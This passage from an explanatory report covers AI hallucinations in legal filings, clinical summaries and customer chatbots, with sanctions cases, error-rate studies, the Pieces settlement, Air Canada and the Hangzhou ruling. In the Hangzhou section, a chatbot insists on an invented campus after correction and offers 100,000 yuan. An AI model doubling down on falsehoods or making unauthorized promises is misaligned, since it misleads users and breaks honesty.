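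That is the right question for deciding whether the prosecution was lawful, but it does not address the prosecutor's conduct. The court did not say how the citation got into the record or whether it would take any action. The CPS had already admitted citing two non-existent authorities in an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* found no indication that the judge in that appeal had applied the *Ayinde* guidance on whether to take further action. After the second case, the CPS reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian newspaper's summary of the Guardian's report.

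### Repeated errors and errors on both sides

NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, opposing counsel identified 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations in the defence lawyer's filings. The judge ordered the lawyer to explain why he shouldn't be sanctioned, but his answer and a new brief both contained more false citations.

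In February 2026 a judge decided a case against the client of a lawyer whose work contained AI errors. *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (Moreno, 2026) quotes her as writing that the lawyer "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a lawyer, apparently the same one, was ordered in October to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. The client suffered the heavier loss, though nothing in these accounts suggests that it knew about the citations.

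In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides cited invented cases. Tom Withers, a lawyer, was suing the Mississippi city over unpaid fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who used AI and a local lawyer who failed to check the result. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find some of the authorities, and in June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case.

The judge held that all four lawyers had broken Rule 11, the federal rule that requires a reasonable inquiry before filing, but she did not find them equally culpable. Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026) reports that she called one local lawyer's omissions "negligent and careless but not purposeful" and found the other local lawyer careless too. She found that the city's out-of-state lawyer, Kathryn Williams, had acted in bad faith. Williams knew that her research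 software was not designed for Mississippi law, and she had ignored her firm's policy on checking its output.

Aycock fined the local lawyers $1,000 each, Williams $2,500, and Withers's out-of-state lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, $3,500, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. She also barred Williams and Wilson from her district's courts for two years. Both clients lost their lawyers, though Aycock accused neither client of wrongdoing.

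### The duty to verify

In both countries a lawyer must verify an authority before citing it, and carelessness is enough to breach that duty. Knowledge and intent mostly affect the penalty. The High Court's warning in June 2025 covered a range from public rebuke to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. US courts have used most of the steps in between:

- One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion, as AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports.
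- A federal judge in Kansas fined a lawyer $5,000, revoked his admission to the court and ordered him to report to disciplinary authorities. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) adds that two of his colleagues had to pay $3,000 each.
- An appeals court ordered lawyers to pay over $30,000 in their opponents' fees, double costs and $15,000 each in punitive sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.
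- The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports.

These penalties are inconsistent. Wilson paid more than Williams, although the reports mention a finding of bad faith only against Williams. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which two judges criticized a lawyer but imposed no sanctions, while a third wanted sanctions like those the court had recently imposed on others. Some variation is reasonable, since a lawyer who admits an error at once deserves a lighter penalty, but lawyers who behave the same way can still face very different consequences.

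Aycock quoted a 2026 ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, which said that if ignorance of the risks of AI had ever been an excuse, it certainly no longer was. Restrepo and colleagues offer a technical argument for the same conclusion. They simulate a greatly simplified language model that produces six pieces of correct legal analysis and then an invented case, and they conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable result of the design. However, they chose the numbers that represent correct and false content, so the simulation can't show when a real chatbot would start inventing cases. Their practical advice, that a lawyer who finds the first six citations correct still has to check the seventh, is sound without the simulation.

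Some judges also expect lawyers to check the other side's citations, and the ABA Journal reports that courts have used increasingly strong language about those who don't. For example, a Minneapolis court did not punish a lawyer who had not looked up his opponent's invented citations, but it called the omission "troubling". Such checks are a useful safeguard, but they make one side's client pay for work that the other side's lawyer should have done.

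### Disclosure rules and verification rules

Lawmakers and courts have started writing more specific rules. Restrepo and colleagues describe a disclosure rule in a Texas federal district, and Demir lists measures in California and Texas. The table also includes California's SB 574 and Florida's new citation rule.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | In force | A brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page |
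| Florida court rule | Adopted in 2026 | Filers verify that authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| California Rule 10.430 | In force since September 2025 | Courts adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output |
| California SB 574 | Signed on 30 September 2026 | Lawyers who use generative AI take reasonable steps to correct erroneous or hallucinated output |
| California State Bar's candour rule | Proposed; comments closed on 6 August 2026 | Lawyers verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate |
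| Texas state court rules | Preliminary approval in June 2026 | Signers state that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |

California Rule 10.430 governs the courts' own use of AI, which matters because judges have also issued orders containing hallucinations. The other two Californian measures overlap. SB 574 applies when a lawyer has used generative AI, whereas the State Bar's proposal would make checking citations part of the duty of candour, whatever tool the lawyer used. The proposal had not been adopted by October.

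Disclosure helps a judge decide which filings to check first. But a lawyer can disclose that he used AI and still not have read the cases, and a lawyer who doesn't know that AI was involved can't disclose it. The local lawyers in *Withers* didn't know their colleagues had used it. If the Guardian is right about the prosecutor, she may have thought she was using an ordinary search engine. Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because a judge can't use a notice that appears on almost every brief to choose which to check first.

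A verification rule avoids these problems because it applies to every citation, including the five cases in *Ayinde*, whose source nobody established. Its weakness is that it repeats a duty lawyers already had. The lawyers in *Mata* broke Rule 11, and signing another statement would not necessarily have made them check their citations. A specific statement about citations may still remind a hurried lawyer to check, and it makes a later claim of ignorance harder to believe.

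A rule that required only proof that a cited authority exists would miss the 42% of matters in which someone misused a real authority. The Texas proposal covers invented quotations and holdings (what a court decided), and Florida's rule requires accurate citation. Both address errors that a quick database search would not reveal.

### Whether sanctions deter

The Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The rising count seems to prove that sanctions don't work, but it combines several things:

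$$\text{recorded cases} = A \times p \times (1-v) \times d .$$

Here $A$ is the number of filings drafted with AI, $p$ is the share of those drafts that contain a false citation, $v$ is the share of faulty drafts that the filer corrects, and $d$ is the share of the remaining errors that a court notices and discusses in a decision. Sanctions are supposed to increase $v$.

Suppose that in one year AI drafting doubles, courts go from noticing 10% of errors to 20%, and filers go from correcting 80% of faulty drafts to 90%. Recorded cases would double even though the share of faulty drafts reaching a court had halved, so the sanctions may well have worked despite the increase. Charlotin's database grew by about that much, with roughly 640 decisions from 2025 at the end of that year and 1,264 from 2026 by mid-October.

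Both $A$ and $d$ have probably increased. AI makes drafting cheaper, and Liu and colleagues expect this to increase the total number of filings. Detection has improved because judges and opponents now know what to look for, and Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker. The count therefore can't show whether lawyers who use AI have become more careful.

Individual cases are better evidence that sanctions sometimes fail. Wilson apologised to Aycock's court in January 2026, then submitted other filings with hallucinations, for which she was sanctioned in Louisiana in March. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* filed more false citations while explaining his earlier ones. But such cases cannot show how often sanctions fail, because a lawyer who paid a fine and has checked every case since does not appear in any database a second time.

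Penalties may also have a limited effect. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they were right on the merits. Wilson testified that she hadn't known AI could invent sources, and a penalty can't deter someone who is unaware of the risk. For a lawyer who does know, lasting career damage may matter more than the fine. AEI describes a Massachusetts judge who refused to let a Florida lawyer appear in a case because a Wyoming court had sanctioned him in 2025 over eight non-existent cases.

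To measure deterrence properly, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings, repeat this each year, and compare courts that punish heavily with those that don't. Present evidence suggests that sanctions have not stopped invented citations, but they may have made them less common than they would otherwise be.

### Citations across eight ChatGPT models

Another hope was that better models would solve the problem by lowering $p$. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version, so people without lawyers were likely to have used it. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and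 reference belonged to different cases.

The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate dropped to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). If the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one invented case at the 1.23% rate and 74% at the 6.57% rate.

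Checking citations has also become harder because newer models include more of them in each document and draw on less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited over 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for a GPT-4o model. A lawyer may recognise a false description of a landmark judgment from memory, but has to look up an obscure case.

GPT-5.1 did far better than GPT-3.5 in the study, although progress was uneven. The study does not cover the models that lawyers were using in late 2026. Its prompts imitated filings that courts had already flagged, so ordinary legal drafting may produce fewer errors. But the count leaves out real cases that the model misdescribed. Specialist legal research tools also hallucinate, so paying for one doesn't remove the need to check citations.

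Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They inserted errors into half of a set of excerpts from old appeal briefs and had AI agents search for them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Real briefs by careful lawyers contain far fewer errors, so a higher share of the flags would be false alarms.

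### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves. Arguably, they should be treated like everyone else because an invented citation does the same damage whoever files it. The opponent has to pay someone to look for it, and the judge loses time that other litigants need. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that such errors may also harm the reputation of the judges falsely named as authors, according to AFP.

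Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* reports that in *D (a child)*, an English judge accepted that a mother without a lawyer had not meant to mislead anyone and that people in her position have difficulty making legal arguments. He still held that every party must make sure the cases it cites are genuine and support its argument. US courts can be harsher. Eight days before Castel fined Mata's lawyers, a court in Maine ruled on an unrepresented litigant who had cited two invented cases. According to Charlotin's entry, the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs.

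Whether the duty to check citations is fair depends partly on whether people can carry it out. In Canada, a free public database called CanLII covers every court, and a Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists. The United States has no equivalent. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial services charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener is free but incomplete. In their test, 132 genuine citations returned no result on CourtListener, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as hallucinated. A person who relied on the same search could delete a genuine case from a brief or be unable to defend citing it.

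Where a free database exists, a court can expect an unrepresented litigant to search it for a case's name and reference. It can't expect them to judge as a lawyer would whether the case supports their argument and is still good law. Courts would be fairer to these litigants if they let them correct a first error and fined only those who ignore a warning or lie about what they did. An opponent who has already spent money dealing with an invented case could still reasonably claim those costs.

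Liu and colleagues recommend clear guidance on AI for people without lawyers, free access to case law and better checking tools. Courts could also check that the cited cases exist when they receive a filing, since they already have the databases. Because such checks can flag real cases by mistake, a court that can't find a case should ask the filer about it rather than automatically reject the filing. Filers would still be responsible for their citations, but the check would catch many invented cases before an opponent had to pay a lawyer to look for them.

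## Claimed error rates: Texas and Pieces Technologies

Lawyers and doctors who use AI have to decide how carefully to check its output, often with little information besides the provider's own figures. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement over one such figure, the hallucination rate of software that summarises hospital patients' records.

### The advertised rates

Pieces Technologies (2023) announced on 9 August that its software had generated more than a million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients. The company gave its hallucination rate as "<.001" and its "severe hallucination rate" as less than 0.1%, and said it guaranteed the low rate by contract. The marketing that Texas objected to gave a much lower severe rate of "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000", according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive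 Claims* (2024).

The percent sign makes a hundredfold difference, because a proportion of 0.001 equals 0.1%, not 0.001%. If the rates refer to summaries, 0.1% allows up to 1,000 severely wrong summaries in a million, and 0.001% allows up to 10. Each patient had about 14 summaries on average, so 1,000 severely wrong ones could have affected as many as 1.4% of the patients.

A rate of 1 in 100,000 is also hard to establish. If a summary has a probability $p$ of containing a severe hallucination, the chance of finding none in $n$ summaries is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to 5% at about 300,000 summaries. Clinicians would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucination to support the claim with 95% confidence, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. A company could instead count the corrections that doctors make as they use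 the software, but it would miss every error that a busy doctor overlooks. The 2023 announcement contains neither a definition of "severe" nor the number of summaries checked.

### The allegation and the settlement

Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. The law firm King & Spalding explains that a statement violates the act if it has the "capacity to deceive an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person", and that the state need not prove actual deception or harm. The test concerns a statement's likely effect on a reader, so a company could violate the act with a figure it believed was accurate.

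At least four major Texas hospitals had given Pieces their patients' data in real time. The Texas Attorney General's press release of 18 September 2024 first states that Pieces made deceptive claims, but later states only that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The release does not give a corrected error rate.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its published rate was accurate. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under its own severity scale. It added that no industry-wide scale existed for such summaries and that nothing showed the public had been at risk. The company also said that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products. That is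 hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's summary, in which Pieces must disclose risks to patients, including physical injury from inaccurate output, though this duty does not mean that the software was found to be unsafe.

The settlement's most important term covers any metric or benchmark that Pieces uses to advertise its generative AI. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) reports that the company must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it is calculated, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. This exception is a weakness, because a hospital could see an audited number without learning what it measures.

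Pieces also agreed not to mislead customers about accuracy or testing. It must tell them what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the software is for, and which known limitations and misuses could cause harm. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks. Pieces paid nothing, although the act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

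Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the advertised rate was false. The agreement didn't establish the software's real error rate, set a maximum rate for clinical software, or define which errors should count as severe.

### One set of outputs, many rates

A hypothetical example shows why the definition matters. A hospital requests 10,000 summaries for 1,000 patients. The software declines 2,000 requests because the records are too unclear, and writes 8,000 summaries of 20 sentences each. Reviewers find 400 hallucinated sentences across 320 summaries and 200 patients. They judge 40 of them severe, each in a different patient's record.

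| Denominator | Any hallucination | Severe only |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 sentences | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 10,000 summaries requested | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 8,000 summaries written | 4% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 patients | 20% | 4% |

The developer could advertise a rate of 0.025% while a critic cited 20%, which is 800 times higher, and both calculations would be correct. The patient figure also rises with the length of stay, because each new summary is another chance for an error.

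Refusals complicate the comparison further. Including the 2,000 refusals in the denominator lowers the rate from 4% to 3.2%. Counting them as failures raises it to 23.2%, the share of requests that did not produce an accurate summary. A system that refused every request would have a hallucination rate of zero but be useless, a problem that Taranukhin and Shwartz also raise for legal AI. Publishing the error and refusal rates separately is the clearest solution. Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one error. When scoring citation checkers, Demir knew of no measured value for this ratio in legal research and tried weights of 1, 5 and 10.

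Real clinical data show the same spread. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had language models write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. The paper does not give the number of notes affected, but it can be estimated. If a share $q$ of sentences is hallucinated, each note has $n$ sentences and errors occur independently, the share of notes with at least one error is

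$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

With 29 sentences per note, this gives about 35%. The true figure can't exceed 42%, which it would reach only if every hallucinated sentence were in a different note.

Asgari and colleagues classed 84 of the 191 sentences as major because they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Counting only major errors lowers the sentence rate to 0.65%. The reviewers also found 286 major omissions, where a note left out something important from the consultation. A hallucination rate excludes these omissions, even though omitting an allergy can harm a patient as much as inventing one.

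The error rate also depends on which test run is used. The 450 notes came from 18 set-ups, each applied to the same 25 consultations. One set-up, in which the model first extracted a list of facts, produced 54 hallucinations, while a simpler one produced nine. A company can fairly advertise the better result only if it sells the set-up that produced it.

The right denominator for an error rate sometimes depends on who is using the rate. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a 2026 crossover study, an AI system checked 213 prescriptions and raised 101 warnings, 42 of which were hallucinated. That is 20% of prescriptions but 42% of warnings, and a pharmacist deciding whether to trust a warning needs the second figure.

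Pieces had a point about the lack of a common severity scale. Bednarczyk et al. (2026) still described structured methods for assessing the risks of AI-written clinical summaries as limited. They adapted an existing safety method that considers how often a fault occurs, how serious it is and how easily someone would detect it. Most advertised rates leave out ease of detection, although a plausible error is more dangerous than an obvious one. Without a standard scale, a company has reason to explain its own, as the settlement requires.

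### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Companies that sell legal research tools made even stronger claims. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) collected several, all from companies that used retrieval. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on content from Westlaw, its legal database.

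The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and preregistered them, recording the questions and their plan before running the test. They put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a claim. Refusals and answers without proper support counted as incomplete.

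In the version that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025, the three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. They did better than GPT-4, so retrieval seems to have helped. LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and had the highest hallucination rate of the three. These figures describe products from 2024, and the researchers noticed the tools changing during the study.

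Abstention also affects this ranking. Thomson Reuters' third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on roughly 17% of questions, about as often as Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to over 60% and accurate ones to 19%, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Among complete answers, its hallucination rate was about 47% (17 out of 36), compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI (17 out of 82).

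Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product, because Ask Practical Law AI was not designed for research into cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had quoted an executive's claim of "nearly zero" hallucinations without acknowledging that he meant AI-Assisted Research, which the study had not tested. This criticism was fair, but LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that, according to the researchers, Thomson Reuters had refused their repeated requests for access. When they later tested AI-Assisted Research, it produced the 33% rate.

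Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The researchers had designed their questions to expose weaknesses, so everyday use may well produce fewer errors. But outsiders can't check an internal test, and 90% accuracy could still mean that one answer in ten is wrong, far more than "nearly zero".

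LexisNexis defended a narrower promise in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, saying that it promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. Such a citation can lead to a real case and still accompany a wrong answer. In a trial question that the researchers left out of their results, Lexis+ AI applied the abortion-law standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A link to *Casey* would have met the company's promise even though it would have misled the lawyer.

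Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, later proposed using "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead of "hallucinations" because people often define a hallucination narrowly as a fabrication (Dahn, 2024, *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*). This is a good suggestion for advertising, because a claim to be free of errors would cover the *Casey* answer, and few companies would risk making that claim.

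### Legal retrieval systems in 2026

A newer test shows how much error rates still depend on the unit being counted. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) studied eight systems, each combining one of two search methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or failed to support it. They also calculated rates that included only contradictions.

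These are the results for GPT-5 on the GDPR questions, in per cent:

| Search method | Claims, all hallucinations | Claims, contradictions only | Answers, all hallucinations | Answers, contradictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 20.1 | 10.7 |
| E5 (matches meaning) | 5.6 | 1.5 | 36.2 | 5.3 |

The keyword system looks better on three measures and worse on the fourth. Its answers contained about 18 claims each, so a rate of 1.5% per claim became 20% per answer. Across all eight systems and both sets of questions, between 8% and 48% of answers contained a hallucination. The systems using Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had the worst results.

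The strict figures should be read with caution because, on the French questions, the keyword system with GPT-5 has a rate of 8.3% for all hallucinations but 16.6% for contradictions alone. Contradictions are only one kind of hallucination, so their rate can't be the higher of the two unless the labels differ, which they probably do.

Another 142 questions written by hand produced similar patterns, with especially high rates where the question contained a false premise. The newest of the eight systems was GPT-5, from 2025. None was a commercial product, so the test can't show whether the tools lawyers buy have improved since 2024. Some users still rely on such tools without checking their output. Demir reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

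### Advertising law as a way to regulate hallucinations

Truth-in-advertising law avoids the hardest questions about false output. Texas objected to statements Pieces had made about its own product, so it didn't matter why the software hallucinated or who was at fault for any particular summary. In the Rytr case, by contrast, the FTC had to connect a writing tool to lies its customers might tell. Texas also needed no AI statute, as McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG’s Landmark AI Settlement* points out, and it could apply a consumer law to software sold to hospitals, as Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* highlights.

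The FTC has brought similar cases. A week after the Texas settlement, it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 the agency alleged that Workado's detector of AI-written text, advertised as 98% accurate, was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. Andrew Ferguson was chairman by then. In his Rytr dissent he had objected to holding a toolmaker responsible for its customers' lies, but he evidently did not object to holding a company responsible for claims about its own accuracy.

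The main weakness of this approach is that it reaches only companies that make claims. A provider with a worse product can avoid enforcement by publishing no error rate. If regulators pursue only companies that publish numbers, cautious companies may stop publishing them, and hospitals would know less. The disclosure duty in the Pieces settlement reduces this risk, because it lets a company keep advertising a number as long as the company explains it. But two companies can explain their rates honestly and still define them too differently for anyone to compare.

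Texas now reads its act broadly enough to reach some companies that advertise no error rate. In *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, Bracewell and Syed (2026) write that the state applies the act to any public-facing content that departs from a company's practices, including old or obscure statements that no consumer relied on. They cite the state's lawsuit against the games company Roblox. On that reading, a blog post about careful testing could create liability, which might make companies say less about safety.

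A requirement that every provider of clinical summaries report errors in the same way would also cover companies that don't publish error rates. It would need a new statute or regulation and an agreed severity scale, and lawmakers would have to decide who checks the reports. Without waiting for that, hospitals can write the definition of an error and the denominator for the rate into their contracts and have their own staff check a random sample of summaries. Pieces was willing to guarantee its rate by contract, but that guarantee is worth little to a hospital that can't count the errors.

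## Chatbots that misinform customers: Air Canada and the Hangzhou ruling

Unlike a hospital, a customer who asks a company's chatbot about a refund lacks the bargaining power to write a definition of error into a contract. If the answer is wrong, the customer has to rely on general law. A tribunal in Canada and a court in China have each decided a customer's claim over a wrong chatbot answer. Both asked whether the company had been careless, but the Canadian customer won and the Chinese customer lost.

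### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare with an online form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. In the same answer, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept such requests after the journey.

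Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars for the flight out and $845.38 for the flight home. An employee had said over the phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent months trying to get it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem, but the dispute remained unresolved.

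Moffatt then brought a small claim in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly telling someone something false or misleading. A claimant has to prove five things, and Rivers found all of them:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
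- The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
- The company made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
- The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

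Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not used those words, and he called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant ones.

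Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to equal the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares with tax, which would have held Air Canada fully to what its chatbot had offered. That difference is $670.88 on the tribunal's own itemised figures, but the decision contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

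In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision may not have gone even that far, because the chatbot could have been a scripted program into which someone had typed the wrong policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt used it in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot was scripted, its error was not a hallucination in the engineers' sense. Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so it applies easily to newer ones.

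The tribunal member had little evidence for his finding of carelessness. Nobody told him how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, so he relied on the contradiction between two parts of the website and the airline's failure to justify it. A company with good testing records might have done better. If such records would have made no difference, the tribunal was applying something close to strict liability and calling it negligence.

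### The invented campus

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a Chinese university, and it described a campus that the university doesn't have. When Liang corrected it, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information proved wrong. After he showed it admissions information from the university's website, it admitted its error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The fullest account of these events is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper from Zhejiang province.

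Liang sued the company behind the chatbot for 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the company had promised compensation. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

Accounts differ on the date of the judgment. The lawyer Ivy Liang dates it to January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025 and cites a notice that the court posted on 29 December. January can't be right, because the notice's title already described the judgment as legally effective. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, published in late January, also dates the dismissal to December. Parties in China normally have 15 days to appeal, so the court probably gave judgment by mid-December. The January date may come from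 press coverage at the end of that month.

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The court first held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make a legally binding declaration of intent. An AI system is neither, so it can't make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.

A company can still express its intention through a machine, as when an online shop automatically confirms an order. But the court found that this company had not used the model to set or communicate an offer. The company also had not indicated that it would be bound by generated text. The court held that ordinary social expectations and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise of this kind.

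Some users may find that last point harder to accept than a judge would. Sixth Tone describes a chatbot that offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and gave a date for signing the contract. The deal never materialised. An experienced user will recognise such an offer as worthless, but someone new to chatbots may not, particularly if it comes with a date.

### A service judged by fault

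Liang's second argument was that the false information itself had harmed him. The court had to decide whether to apply the fault rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code or the strict liability that applies to defective products. It chose fault because China's interim rules on generative AI, issued by regulators in 2023, treat such systems as services. It gave four supporting reasons:

- A general chatbot has no specific use against which an inspector could check its quality.
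- The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in the sense of the Civil Code.
- The provider can't sufficiently foresee or control each answer.
- Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The third reason is weaker than it looks, because a provider can measure roughly how often false answers occur even if it can't foresee which users will receive them. A manufacturer that knows a few of its kettles will be faulty is in the same position, and strict liability exists partly for such cases. The first reason is better. A kettle that gives someone an electric shock has plainly failed, but a chatbot may be asked for a fact, a guess or a short story, so a false statement is not always a failure.

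### The duty of care

Because Liang claimed for lost money and opportunity, not for harm to his body, property or reputation, the court held that he also had to show that the provider had breached a duty of care. It described three duties. A provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings at the right moment when major interests are at stake. It must also use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable.

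The court credited this provider with the following safeguards, the last two of which CTILS reports:

- notices about the limits of AI output on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in prominent places on the chat screen;
- retrieval and other techniques to improve reliability;
- completion of the national security filing and assessment required for the model;
- several layers of guardrails for security and reliable output.

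Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for 浙江法治报, says that a provider breaches its duty simply by generating prohibited content, but that it owes only reasonable effort on accuracy. A false answer therefore doesn't by itself prove a breach. The court expects more effort in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

This standard is easy for a court to apply, because a judge can see whether a warning was on the screen, but meeting it does not show that the measures worked. Retrieval did not prevent this chatbot from inventing a campus, and the warnings did not prevent it from repeating the claim after Liang objected. If common industry practice is enough, a company also has little legal reason to do better than its competitors. The court partly addressed this problem by calling the duty adjustable, so practices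 that are optional now can become compulsory as more companies adopt them.

The claim would have failed even if the provider had been careless. Liang said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information and pursuing his claim, but he gave the court no evidence of any loss. The court also found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions about where to apply.

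### Why Moffatt won and Liang lost

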